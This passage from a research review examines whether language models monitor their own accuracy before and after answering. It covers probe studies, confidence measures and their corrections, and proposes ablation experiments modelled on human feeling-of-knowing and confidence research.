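Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that factual recall and arithmetic reasoning may rely on different internal checks. But the trivia direction predicted success on simple sums about as well as it did on trivia, so arithmetic itself doesn't prevent the transfer. Unlike the sums, the word problems need several steps, which the model hasn't yet taken when the probe reads its hidden state.

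The hidden states did contain some information about success on word problems. Probes trained on those problems classified about 65% to 67% of them correctly, where guessing seems to give 50%. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues had used trivia to choose one layer for each model. When the layer that worked best for word problems was used instead, the trivia direction's AUROC rose to between 0.55 and 0.68, although choosing a layer after seeing the results slightly inflates them.

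A probe can also rank new questions well but put the cut-off between likely success and likely failure in the wrong place. In Ministral 8B, the trivia direction had an AUROC of 0.84 on cities, but with the cut-off learned from trivia, it classified them no better than guessing. Anyone using a probe to decide when a model should decline to answer would need to set a new cut-off for each subject.

### Accuracy nearby, consistency further away

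A signal that carries over to a new subject may not measure quite the same thing there. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to estimate, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the correct option. The questions covered medicine, arithmetic, science and other academic subjects, and the test topics differed from the training topics.

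Before training, the models' stated estimates had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, estimates from a probe had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy. Because the two figures come from different kinds of estimate, training may not account for the whole difference. The researchers also trained a small set of extra weights inside each model along with the probe, so training may have created part of the signal instead of revealing one already there.

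Yax and colleagues then compared the trained estimates with output consistency, which is how strongly a model concentrates its answers on one option. If the model gives probabilities *p* to *M* options, the definition is:

output consistency = 1 − *H*(*p*) / log *M*

Here *H* is entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. Consistency is 0 when every option is equally likely and 1 when the model always chooses the same one. Suppose a model has to choose the capital of Australia from Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth:

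| Model's probabilities | Accuracy | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97% Canberra, 1% each for the others | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 97% Sydney, 1% each for the others | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 25% each | 0.25 | 0 |

A model that almost always names Sydney as the capital of Australia is as consistent as one that almost always names Canberra, so an estimate of correctness based on consistency will be high for both. A competent model is usually right when it is consistent, so consistency and correctness go together on most questions, but they can be told apart on questions the model consistently gets wrong.

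In the medical test, one Qwen model's trained estimate had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It was far too high for many questions on which the model reliably chose the same wrong option. In arithmetic, its correlation was 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. The average results across models show a similar difference:

| Training questions | Test questions | Correlation with accuracy minus correlation with consistency |
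|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | Academic subjects or medicine | −0.14 |
| Academic subjects or medicine | All sets | −0.13 |

Yax and colleagues attribute this to distance from the training data. The arithmetic test used easy multiplications, and the models had trained on easy additions and harder multiplications. The other tests covered topics absent from training, such as philosophy and ophthalmology. Arithmetic could differ for some other reason, so the researchers also measured how similar each test question was to its nearest training questions. The estimates were closer to accuracy for similar questions and closer to consistency for dissimilar ones.

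They compare the two signals to first-person and third-person knowledge. A model can use its own consistency on any question, but it can learn that it tends to fail at a certain kind of question only from its results on similar ones, as an outside observer could. Steyvers and colleagues built their training targets from consistency, which may help explain why the training improved judgements in new subjects.

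The signal that carried over furthest is closer to confidence in a provisional answer than to FOK, because the models saw the options before making their estimates. People's confidence may have a similar basis. Yax and colleagues cite an experiment by Caziot and Mamassian in which people's confidence in their perceptual judgments followed their consistency more closely than their accuracy.

### Confidence after answering open questions

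Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, studied a post-answer signal in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The signal was the average log-probability of the tokens in the model's answer, which reflects how readily the model produced that answer. The models never stated their confidence. Each model answered 8,000 factual questions at each of seven settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses tokens, for a total of 224,000 trials.

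An earlier version of the study used the meta-d′ ratio, but Cacioli abandoned it because it requires a choice between two options, which open questions don't offer. Researchers can still calculate the ratio by treating right and wrong answers as the two kinds of stimulus and the model's confidence as the response. But d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of correctness and confidence, so their ratio stays near 1 however good the monitoring is. The remaining differences mostly reflect whether confidence varies more among right answers or among wrong ones, a property that had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the models' ratios.

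The replacement is the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes:

normalised information = *I*(correctness; confidence) / *H*(correctness)

The numerator is mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about whether an answer is right once the model's confidence in it is known. The denominator is the uncertainty before the confidence is known. Suppose a model is confident in 50 of its 100 answers and gets 40 of those right, but gets only 10 of the other 50 right. Half of all its answers are right, so the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. Knowing the confidence lowers this to 0.72 bits, so the measure is (1 − 0.72) / 1 = 0.28. The measure ranges from 0, when confidence gives no information about whether an answer is right, to 1, when it removes all uncertainty.

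Cacioli divided confidence into eight levels and subtracted the information expected by chance. These are the results for trivia questions at a temperature of 1:

| Model | Science and technology | Next weakest subject | Strongest subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.140 | Geography, 0.241 | Sports, 0.350 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.148 | Geography, 0.184 | Popular culture, 0.303 |
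| Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.256 | Sports, 0.269 | Popular culture, 0.331 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 0.079 | Geography, 0.084 | Popular culture, 0.275 |

Confidence was least informative on science and technology questions in all four models, but for Gemma and the base version of Llama the gap to the next-lowest subject was tiny. The large number of trials also makes the evidence for this result look stronger than it is, because the models all answered the same 634 science questions.

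The measure is also limited because dividing by the uncertainty in correctness adjusts for the balance of right and wrong answers, but not for how easy right and wrong answers are to tell apart. The meta-d′ ratio is meant to make that second adjustment. On both sets of questions, the new measure gave the same ranking of the four models as AUROC, so it added little here.

The July 2026 version also corrects the scoring. The original program often marked a right answer wrong when it appeared inside a longer sentence, and it missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. Cacioli withdrew the claim that less accurate models had more informative confidence. The four models' rankings on accuracy and on informative confidence had been exact opposites, but after the correction the rank correlation was −0.80 for trivia and zero for the second set of questions. Mistral fell from first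 to third in how informative its confidence was. Cacioli also withdrew the claim that arts and literature was every model's strongest subject.

The finding about science became more uniform after the correction, since geography had previously been Gemma's weakest subject. But about 18% of the answers the new program rejects are still right. If it rejects more right answers in science than in other subjects, confidence about science could look less informative than it is.

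### The effect of number format

Another study shows how the meta-d′ ratio can create apparent differences between subjects. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same 3,000 trivia questions in two formats. One stored the model's numbers with 16 bits each, and the other used quantisation, which saves memory by storing them less precisely:

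| Subject | Ratio, quantised | Ratio, 16-bit | AUROC, quantised | AUROC, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 0.61 | 1.54 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| History | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Geography | 1.21 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Science | 1.35 | 1.44 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

Arts went from the worst-monitored subject to the best when measured by the ratio, while the subjects' ranking by AUROC stayed the same. Cacioli reports a rank correlation of 0.00 between the two sets of ratios. The published values give −0.20, but the difference hardly matters with only four subjects.

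The change of format is unlikely to have reorganised the model's monitoring. The study uses the ratio that Cacioli rejects for open questions in the other paper. The ratio is also unstable when d′, its denominator, is small, and d′ was as low as 0.37. The AUROC results are more believable. Science again had the lowest AUROC, although the 16-bit model answered science questions correctly more often than arts or history questions. But this isn't independent confirmation, because the same model was one of the four in the larger study and both studies used trivia questions.

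Cacioli originally aimed to improve the model's confidence about science by training it on science questions. This doubled the gap in average log-probability between right and wrong science answers, from 0.076 to 0.152, but didn't detectably improve meta-d′. Training on geography raised the science gap almost as much, to 0.133. The effect of training therefore carried over from geography to science, but a wider gap doesn't mean better monitoring if the confidence values also become more spread out.

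### Stated confidence in 33 models

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) offers broader evidence using a different signal, stated confidence. It covers 33 models, including recent Claude, Gemini and GPT models, answering up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions. The average AUROC was highest for applied and professional subjects, at 0.75, and lowest for natural science and formal reasoning, at about 0.66 each.

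Applied subjects still ranked first in all 500 resamplings of the questions. They also had the lowest average accuracy, so their high AUROC isn't just a result of easier questions. The weak result for science fits the studies of trivia, but after statistical correction, science was reliably worse than applied subjects only.

These averages can't safely describe an individual model. When Cacioli split the questions in half at random, the pattern of strong and weak subjects in one half typically correlated at only 0.16 with the pattern in the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, had an AUROC of 0.89 for applied subjects and 0.49 for science, but its run was incomplete, with 981 questions.

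An error in the first version shows how easily data processing can create a striking profile. The program filled in a confidence of 50 whenever it couldn't find one, which affected 980 of GPT-oss-120B's 1,500 answers. The model's AUROC was 0.53 with the filled-in values and 0.80 without them.

### Different accuracy is not a different mechanism

Uneven results across subjects need not mean that a model monitors each subject separately, because the same signal can be more informative about some questions than others. In Llama 3.3 70B, a single direction found with trivia and scored the same way each time had an AUROC of 0.88 on cities, 0.77 on medals and 0.50 on word problems.

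The mix of questions can have the same effect. The score that perfectly separates easy questions from hard ones has an AUROC of 0.80 when the model gets 80% of the easy half and 20% of the hard half right. In a subject where those rates are 60% and 40%, its AUROC is only 0.60, although it separates the questions just as well and the model still gets half of them right.

Similar accuracy doesn't prove a single mechanism either. In the experiments by Yax and colleagues, the trained estimates could predict success well by tracking accuracy on familiar material or consistency elsewhere. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that the directions learned from their smaller sets of questions were mostly at right angles to one another, although each probe generally worked reasonably well on its own training set. The directions could be separate signals, or each probe could have picked up features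 that correlate with success only in its own set.

### No direct comparison of the two signals

The studies of signals before and after answering also concern different kinds of carry-over. The pre-answer studies test whether a signal learned from some questions works on others, while the post-answer studies mostly measure how accurate a signal is in each subject. The human studies test whether people who monitor themselves well in one task also do so in another. Even if all these results are correct, they can't show which of a model's signals is more general.

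The closest match to the human method is a correlation across the models in Cacioli's atlas. Models with a higher AUROC in one school or professional subject tended to have a slightly higher one in another, with an average correlation of 0.17. The correlation was no higher between subjects in the same broad group, which is weak evidence against separate monitoring for each group. But each subject's score was based on few questions. If those scores had a reliability of 0.2, a true correlation of about 0.87 would produce the observed 0.17. The atlas also has no pre-answer judgements to compare.

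Even this weak relation disappeared when the format changed as well as the questions. Twenty of the models had also taken the battery in which they kept or withdrew their answers. After Cacioli corrected a scoring error in an analysis of the battery, the models' AUROCs on it had a rank correlation of 0.00 with their AUROCs from stated confidence in the atlas. Cacioli collected judgements both before and after answering on the same questions only in the battery's task with hints, so the battery can't show whether either judgement carries over to another task.

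Kale's experiments recorded both signals on the same questions about facts, logic and mathematics, so their data could support a direct comparison. Steyvers and colleagues found similar gains in new subjects for both kinds of judgement, so there is no sign in their results that one is more general. However, the two judgements differed in form as well as timing.

In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) say they know of no work on whether language models have one general monitoring mechanism or several, or on whether the answer depends on the type of judgement. They cite evidence that monitoring accuracy differs between subjects, but it comes from an earlier version of Cacioli's four-model study, which used the meta-d′ ratio.

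## How could the human pattern be tested in a language model?

Researchers could ablate a model's pre-answer and post-answer signals one at a time and measure both judgements after each ablation. The result would match the human pattern most closely if one ablation mainly harmed the judgement before answering and the other mainly harmed the judgement afterwards. But the way language models work can produce half of this result automatically, and question difficulty or general damage to the model can look like a loss of self-monitoring.

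### Three predictions

| Claim about people | Prediction for a model | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The judgements depend on different brain areas | The two signals depend on different layers, attention heads or directions | The same components matter equally for both |
| Confidence accuracy carries over between kinds of memory better than FOK accuracy | The post-answer signal keeps more of its accuracy in a new subject | The pre-answer signal keeps as much or more |
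| Damage can impair either judgement and spare the other | Each of two ablations lowers mainly one judgement | Both judgements fall under either ablation |

A language model has no medial or lateral side, so only the general form of the anatomical claim can be tested. One approach is to look for the attention heads that each judgement needs. An attention head is a part of a layer that lets one token draw on information from earlier tokens. If removing one set of *a* heads harms the first judgement and removing another set of *b* heads harms the second, researchers should compare the overlap with chance. In a model with *N* heads:

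heads shared by chance = *a* × *b* / *N*

With 1,000 heads and sets of 100 and 50, the overlap expected by chance is five heads. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) uses this formula for lesions that imitate different language impairments. Across 13 pairs of lesions, the paired lesions shared 517 heads in total, compared with 165 expected by chance. Lesions with different effects can therefore overlap substantially, perhaps because some heads matter for many kinds of output, so an overlap above chance would not show that the two judgements are the same.

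Researchers could also look for a difference in location by training judgements before and after answering in the same model and comparing where the weights change. Fu and colleagues found that training models on facts changed the weights more in the early and middle layers, while training the pre-answer judgement changed them mostly in late layers. Researchers would also need to train an unrelated yes-or-no judgement for comparison, such as whether a question is about geography, because late layers might change whenever a model learns to say yes or no.

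To test transfer, researchers would train both probes on one subject and apply them to another. The post-answer signal usually starts with a higher AUROC, so a fair comparison uses the share of above-chance accuracy that each probe keeps:

share kept = (AUROC of the transferred probe − 0.5) / (AUROC of a probe trained on the new subject − 0.5)

Suppose the transferred pre-answer probe scores 0.60 and a pre-answer probe trained on the new subject scores 0.70, while the post-answer scores are 0.74 and 0.80. Measured above a chance score of 0.50, the pre-answer signal has kept 50% of its accuracy and the post-answer signal 80%, as the human results would predict.

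### Questions, answers and labels

The test of selective impairment could use these steps:

1. Collect several thousand questions with known answers, from at least two subjects.
2. Have the model answer each question without options, and mark the answer right or wrong.
3. Save the hidden states from that same run at two positions: after the question but before any reasoning, and after the finished answer.
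4. Train a probe at each position, using the same training questions and the same correctness labels for both.
5. Test each probe at both positions, on new questions.
6. Ablate each signal in turn and measure both judgements again.

The two probes need the same questions and labels. Otherwise, any difference between their results could come from those instead of from the signals. The earlier probe also has to be applied before the model first states its conclusion. In Kirin's *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, 56% of the gradable answers to one set of logic questions contained the correct conclusion before the line marked as the final answer. A probe that used the text up to that line could be checking a stated conclusion instead of forecasting one.

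A signal measured before the model answers, across all questions, matches feeling of knowing only loosely, so the test should include questions whose answers the model can recognise but can't produce unaided. Researchers could select questions that the model gets wrong on all ten attempts, then offer it four options for each. Unlike a person, a model can repeat the same recognition test without remembering earlier attempts. If researchers shuffle the options each time and require four correct choices out of four, random guessing will succeed on an average of one question in 256. A model that consistently rules out the wrong options could still pass without knowing the answer.

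For these questions, both probes would predict whether the model recognises the answer, one from the hidden state before the options appear and the other from the hidden state after the model has chosen. Similarly, in Chua and colleagues' brain-scanning experiment, participants rated their feeling of knowing before choosing between names and their confidence afterwards.

### Each probe at both positions

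Researchers need to test each probe on the hidden states the other was trained on, because a weak signal can make one shared direction in those states look like two. Kirin found an example using probes that ranked finished answers in a model that passes hidden states through the same layers four times. The direction was probably similar on every pass, but the signal on the first was too weak for a probe to estimate it well. On the fourth pass, a probe trained on the first had accuracy 0.11 to 0.21 lower than one trained on the fourth, which on its own would suggest that the model stored the information differently on the two passes. But on the first pass, the probe trained on the fourth did about as well as the first pass's own probe at two of the three layers tested, and only slightly worse at the third.

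Pre-answer signals are usually weaker than post-answer ones, so the same asymmetry could easily appear between the two positions. If the post-answer probe works before the answer but the pre-answer probe fails afterwards, a shared direction is still plausible. If each probe fails at the other's position, the case for different directions is stronger. A change between the positions in how hidden states vary across questions could explain such a failure, but a change in the average hidden state could not, because it adds the same amount to every question's score and leaves the AUROC unchanged.

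### Changes at the answer cannot reach the question

A language model's hidden states can't depend on later text, so ablating something only at the answer tokens leaves the hidden states at the question unchanged. The pre-answer signal will therefore stay intact whatever the ablation removes, which guarantees half of the double dissociation.

To avoid this, the ablation has to act at every position or change the model's weights, so that it can impair both judgements. Researchers should also report how much the ablation changes the hidden states before and after the answer. If the hidden states before the answer hardly vary along a direction from one question to another, removing that direction there is a weak test of whether the pre-answer signal can persist without it.

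An ablation at every position may also change the model's answers, and therefore their correctness labels. Researchers can keep the labels the same by giving the ablated model the intact model's answers. The ablated model would then judge some answers it might not have given, so researchers should repeat the test with its own answers and new labels. A selective impairment would be more convincing if it appeared in both tests.

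A small effect is also hard to interpret if the ablation covers only one layer. Kumaran and colleagues found that their ablation only partly disrupted confidence reports, and they suggest that other layers or pathways may have compensated. Before concluding that a judgement doesn't need a signal, researchers should try removing it from several layers at once.

### Removing a direction disables its own probe

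A common way to ablate a signal is amnesic probing, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as removing a probe's direction from the hidden states and measuring how the model's output changes. If *w* is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the hidden state *h* becomes:

*h*′ = *h* − (*w* · *h*) *w*

The trap is to use the same probe to measure the damage. Its score for the new hidden state is:

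*w* · *h*′ = *w* · *h* − (*w* · *h*)(*w* · *w*) = 0

After the subtraction, every question gets the same score, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. This would happen even if the model had never used the direction. The drop shows that the subtraction worked, but it is not evidence about the model's monitoring.

Researchers could instead train a new probe on the altered hidden states, but some ablation methods guarantee that this probe will fail too. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) compares three methods, including LEACE, which provably removes all the information about a property that a linear probe could use. The new probe should therefore be trained on a later layer, to show whether the model still computes the signal from the remaining information. A nonlinear probe may also detect information that a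 linear ablation leaves behind.

The model's own behaviour is an even better outcome to measure. *Amnesic Probing* (2020), which introduced the method, aims to measure a behavioural outcome rather than extract information. Before the model answers, researchers could ask it for the percentage chance that it will succeed. After it answers, they could ask for the percentage chance that its answer is right. Using the same scale both times would avoid a problem in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, where one judgement was a rating and the other a choice between two questions.

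### An invented example

Suppose researchers ablate the pre-answer signal (ablation A) and the post-answer signal (ablation B) at every position, then measure the AUROC of the model's stated confidence. These invented figures show two possible outcomes:

| Condition | Separable signals: before answering | Separable signals: after answering | Shared signal: before answering | Shared signal: after answering |
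|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Ablation A | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Ablation B | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

When the signals are separable, ablation A lowers the AUROC by 0.14 for the judgement before answering and by 0.01 for the one afterwards. Ablation B lowers it by 0.01 before and by 0.18 after. The two ablations are unlikely to be doing the same damage in different amounts, because A harms the judgement before answering more than B does, but harms the one afterwards less.

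The AUROC scale doesn't explain the pattern either. Converting the figures to *d*, the distance between the evidence for right and wrong answers, gives this:

| Condition | *d* before answering | *d* after answering |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.82 | 1.41 |
| Ablation A | 0.29 | 1.35 |
| Ablation B | 0.78 | 0.58 |

Each ablation still affects mainly one judgement, whether losses are measured in absolute or proportional terms. This pattern rules out a single signal that serves both judgements in the same way, but not a single monitor with two different inputs.

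In the shared-signal outcome, ablating either direction makes both judgements clearly worse. This means that the model needs both directions for both judgements or that the directions overlap, even though the probes may have found different directions.

Alternatively, ablation A could lower both judgements while ablation B lowers only the later one. In that case, the model might be using its forecast as one input to its confidence and adding a check of the finished answer. A one-way dependence between the signals would explain this single dissociation better than two independent signals would.

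### Is the signal more than question difficulty?

Ablation A might lower forecasts only because it removes information about how hard a question is. Kirin's study shows how much a question's difficulty can contribute. The probe read hidden states from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, using only answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. On the first set of logic questions, its AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens the model had written.

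On a second set of 1,164 questions, Kirin added six facts about each question to the comparison, including its length, the number of steps its proof needed, and which option was correct. That last fact made the comparison demanding. Together, the six facts and the token probabilities reached an AUROC of 0.681, almost the same as the 0.683 from the hidden states alone. Adding the hidden states raised the AUROC to 0.734, but the 95% interval for the gain (−0.006 to 0.109) included zero.

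A stricter control compares a right and a wrong answer to the same question, which holds difficulty constant. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 such pairs, while the token probabilities and question facts did so in 52%. The hidden states therefore held information beyond difficulty. But a simple classifier using only the words in the question and those 48 tokens did just as well, at 75%. The probe also succeeded mainly on pairs in which the wrong answer reached its conclusion first, so it may have detected signs of an early conclusion. On school mathematics problems, the probe was right in 53% of pairs, indistinguishable from chance.

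In the within-question control, a pre-answer probe must score exactly 0.5, because it gives every attempt at a question the same value. To test the post-answer judgement, researchers could have the model answer each question several times and check whether its confidence still separates right from wrong answers to the same question after ablation A. If it does, the model can still assess its answers without the information it used to forecast success.

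Researchers could measure how much the pre-answer judgement improves a prediction based on the question's length, subject and other models' success rates. They could then test whether ablation A reduces that improvement or only the part of the judgement that reflects the question's difficulty.

### Another model's hidden states

If a second model's hidden states predict the first model's success equally well, the signal probably isn't specific to the first model. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) used this control with pre-answer probes. On complete test sets, another model's hidden states often predicted a model's success as well as its own did. One reason was that the models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions. Their outcomes matched on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems.

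When tested only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, probes of a model's own hidden states had an advantage for facts but not for mathematics. In a comparison that included a larger model, the advantage on two sets of factual questions was 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC, averaged across layers. Even this may be too high, because if a probe has learned to use signs of the other model's success, those signs will mislead it on questions where the two models disagree.

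Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, applied the control to models that read both images and text. They used a probe on a model's hidden states, taken before it had answered any questions, to predict its accuracy under various image conditions, such as blur or low resolution. They scored the probe by the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy after removing what other models' average accuracy could explain, so a score of 0 meant that the probe's predictions captured nothing specific to that model.

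For one model, GLM-4.6V-Flash, a probe of its own hidden states scored 0.44 at predicting its weaknesses, while probes of two other models' hidden states scored 0.35 and 0.33 on the same target. The advantage of its own hidden states was only 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.28, so the result doesn't establish that the model has special knowledge of its own weaknesses. Kim and Moon don't rule out a signal they failed to detect, because each probe had only about 70 image conditions to learn from.

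In an ablation study, a second model should predict whether the first model answers correctly, using only the question for the pre-answer comparison and both the question and the first model's answer for the post-answer comparison. If the second model predicts correctness as well as the first does after reading the answer, the first model's post-answer signal may reflect what any competent reader could notice.

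### Random directions and general damage

Removing any information could make a model worse at judging itself, so researchers should also remove the same number of random directions. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues show why this matters. They removed information about grammatical relations from BERT, an older language model, and measured how often it still predicted words correctly. The intact model was right 94% of the time:

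| Removal method | Directions removed | Accuracy after targeted removal | Accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly train a probe and remove its directions | 779 | 9% | 5% |
| Remove differences between group averages | 41 | 79% | 94% |

With the repeated method, the model's accuracy collapsed, but removing random directions lowered it even more, so the collapse was not evidence that the model needed grammatical information. The other method caused a smaller drop that removing random directions did not reproduce, which is much better evidence that the model needed this information.

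Answers fall into only two groups, right and wrong, so the better method would remove a single direction. Removing a random direction would be a weak control, because one direction among several thousand usually carries very little information. A stronger control would be to remove a direction along which questions differ as much as they do along the correctness direction, such as one that separates geography questions from sport questions.

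Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also gave the altered model the correct grammatical labels, and its accuracy returned to normal. That check wouldn't work here because correctness labels would give the model the right judgement. Researchers could instead copy the removed component from a question the model answers correctly into one it gets wrong. If the component drives forecasts, the model's forecast should rise and its confidence after answering should change much less.

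Even when a lesion has a larger effect than random removal, the effect may come from general damage. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026), one lesion made the models so much worse at predicting text that the main result could partly reflect overall damage. The paper recommends removing varying amounts and comparing lesions that cause the same overall decline. Researchers could do this here by adjusting the strength of ablations A and B until both reduce the share of correct answers equally. If each ablation still mainly affects a different judgement, general damage is a poor explanation.

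### How many questions are enough?

The test needs enough questions to show that the two drops in AUROC differ from each other, not only that each is significant. In the invented example, ablation A lowers the AUROC by 0.13 more for the judgment before answering than for the one after. Suppose researchers test 720 questions, as many as Kale held out for each subject, and the model answers half of them correctly. If the four AUROCs used to calculate that difference were independent, a standard formula would give a 95% interval of about ±0.07 around it, so 720 questions would be enough to detect it.

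To have an 80% chance of detecting a smaller difference of 0.03, researchers would need about 8,000 test questions under the same assumptions. Using the same questions for every measurement should reduce that number, because some of the chance variation will cancel out.

The balance of right and wrong answers matters as well as the number of questions. In one of Kirin's tests on school mathematics, the model answered 94% of 600 problems correctly, which left only 21 wrong answers in the part set aside for testing. Kirin had set a minimum of 30 in advance, so the test could not go ahead as planned. Questions whose answers the model recognises but can't recall will also be a small part of any collection, so researchers may need to start with many more questions than they analyse.

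Researchers should choose the layers, ablation strengths and data splits before they see the test results. When Kirin repeated the difficulty analysis with 31 equally valid data splits, the interval for the hidden states' contribution excluded zero in 16 of them.

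## What would a match, or its absence, show about a model's metacognition?

A match with the human pattern would be weak evidence that a model has two monitors, one that forecasts success and one that checks answers, because a single monitor with more information after an answer could produce the same pattern. A model without the pattern could still have metacognition, since the definition doesn't require two monitors. Neither result would be much evidence about whether the model is conscious.

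### A full match

In a full match, each ablation would impair mainly one judgement, the two signals would depend on different components, and the post-answer signal would carry over better to new subject areas. One could reasonably conclude that the model, as people may, uses one process to estimate from the question whether it can find an answer and another to evaluate the answer it found.

However, parts of this match would be weak evidence that separate processes make the two judgements. Any two judgements made at different points in a text will probably depend on somewhat different components of the model. Confidence after answering can also be based on the answer itself, which is evidence in any subject, so it may transfer better to new subjects even if one process makes both judgements. The selective impairments are stronger evidence, but one process with two stages or two inputs can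 produce those too, as Plaut's reading network did.

Language models also learn from human writing, in which people often say that they ought to know something or doubt what they have just said. A model could learn from this when people sound sure, and its stated confidence could then resemble theirs for reasons unrelated to how it monitors itself. Imitation less easily explains an ablation that makes one judgement less accurate without affecting the other.

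### How much a match is worth

Bayes' rule gives the weight of a match as a ratio:

new odds = old odds × (chance of a match with two monitors / chance of a match with one monitor)

Suppose a match is 80% likely if the model has two monitors and 60% likely if it has one monitor with different inputs. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.6 = 1.33, so someone who thought two monitors 50% likely would move to 57% after seeing a match. Matches in three models would raise this to 70% if they were independent, but models with similar architectures and training data are not independent, so the real figure would be lower.

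Other results would discriminate better. The probabilities here are invented, but they show what makes a result useful:

| Result | Chance with two monitors | Chance with one monitor | Odds of two monitors multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human pattern appears | 80% | 60% | 1.33 |
| The human pattern does not appear | 20% | 40% | 0.5 |
| One judgement fails although its inputs are intact | 50% | 10% | 5 |
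| One ablation disables both judgements and leaves their inputs intact | 10% | 50% | 0.2 |

The last two results are more informative because they concern the step that turns information into a judgement. Suppose an ablation ruins a model's forecasts. Researchers could check whether the hidden states still encode how familiar and difficult each question is, and whether the model's confidence after answering still responds to both. If so, the ablation has probably left the forecast's inputs intact and damaged something used only for forecasting.

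A single monitor should instead have a stage that both judgements pass through. Researchers could look for an ablation that disables both judgements while the same inputs remain available. They would also have to show that the model can still give sensible percentages for other things, such as the chance of rain in a given city in July, because the ablation might only have damaged its ability to report a percentage.

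If the odds start even, a match followed by a selective failure with intact inputs would raise the probability of two monitors to 87%. Finding a match and then a shared stage would lower it to 21%. Both figures assume that, under each hypothesis, the first result doesn't change the chance of the second.

### A partial match

Many results would match the human pattern only partly. If only the pre-answer ablation harmed both judgements, the model might be basing its confidence on its forecast. But that ablation might also have removed information about the question's difficulty, which two separate monitors could both need.

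The selective impairments should count for more than the other two predictions, because the human evidence for them is stronger. The claim about carry-over depends heavily on one direct comparison, and brain stimulation studies have complicated the proposed split between medial and lateral areas. If a model doesn't fit one of these two claims, the claim may be wrong about people. For example, a model might show both selective impairments but have forecasts that carry over to new subjects better than its later confidence does.

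### One shared signal

If either ablation made both judgements less accurate, the simplest explanation would be that the model has a single monitor for both. A single monitor would also explain why Kale could predict much of the post-answer signal from hidden states before the answer.

Two monitors could still produce this result if they relied on the same information. Question difficulty is the obvious candidate, so the test should hold difficulty constant by including right and wrong answers to the same question.

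If both judgements rely on a shared monitor, training one should also improve the other. Steyvers and colleagues found little transfer, but repeating their experiment with matching formats would be a better test.

### A separation unlike the human one

A model's monitoring may divide in some way other than before and after an answer. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) distinguishes a model's confidence that it can answer a question from its awareness of which answer it will give. In one game, most of the models tested seemed to use an internal confidence signal to make decisions, even after allowing for surface features of the questions. A second game tested whether models could anticipate their own answers, and the pattern of success across models looked rather different.

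If this difference is real, a model can be good at predicting whether it will succeed but poor at predicting what it will say. Comparing FOK with retrospective confidence would miss this division in self-monitoring. But the two games also make different demands, so a model could do badly at one because it handles the instructions poorly. As with patients, researchers would need to match the tasks before concluding that the abilities are separate.

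### Absence of the pattern is not absence of metacognition

Liu and colleagues define metacognition as the ability to monitor and regulate one's own cognitive processes, which a system with a single monitor can do. They add that research on language models has no agreed definition, and that some researchers use the word for little more than a model revising its output after feedback. Under any of these definitions, how many monitors a model has is a separate question from whether it monitors itself at all.

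In the invented example, failing to find the human pattern halves the odds that the model has two monitors. It might not change the odds that the model has any metacognition, because a model with one good monitor could be as likely to lack the pattern as a model with none. A real separation could also go undetected if the ablation was too weak or missed a second copy of the signal.

There would be stronger evidence against metacognition if a model's judgements predicted its success no better than an outsider could from the same text. If those judgements also had no influence on whether the model answered, searched for information or tried again, there would be little reason to say that it monitors or regulates its own processing.

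### Should human brain organisation be the standard?

People are a good starting point because they are the clearest example of a system with metacognition, so a test that healthy people fail is probably too strict. The human findings also let researchers write down predictions before looking at a model, which makes it harder to find a pattern in the results afterwards and call it meaningful.

Human research also points to likely mistakes. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that people often invent explanations for their own behaviour, and that apparent insight into memory can come from shallow cues such as familiarity. They describe a similar history in animal research, where some animals behaved as if they knew when they were uncertain, critics offered simpler explanations, and progress eventually required neural as well as behavioural evidence.

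However, the human brain's organisation may reflect problems that a language model doesn't have. Fleming and Dolan linked prospective judgements to medial prefrontal cortex partly because that region connects to memory structures in the temporal lobes. A language model has no equivalent connections. It uses the same layers to process the question and the answer, and it can attend to every earlier token as it writes.

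Different systems can also do the same job in different ways. If two models were equally good at predicting their failures and asking for help, it would be odd to say that only one had metacognition because its signals were in separate layers. The human evidence is therefore more useful for designing experiments and controls than as a test that models must pass. It is better to compare models by how well their monitoring works and whether they use it than by where it happens.

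### Higher-order theories of consciousness

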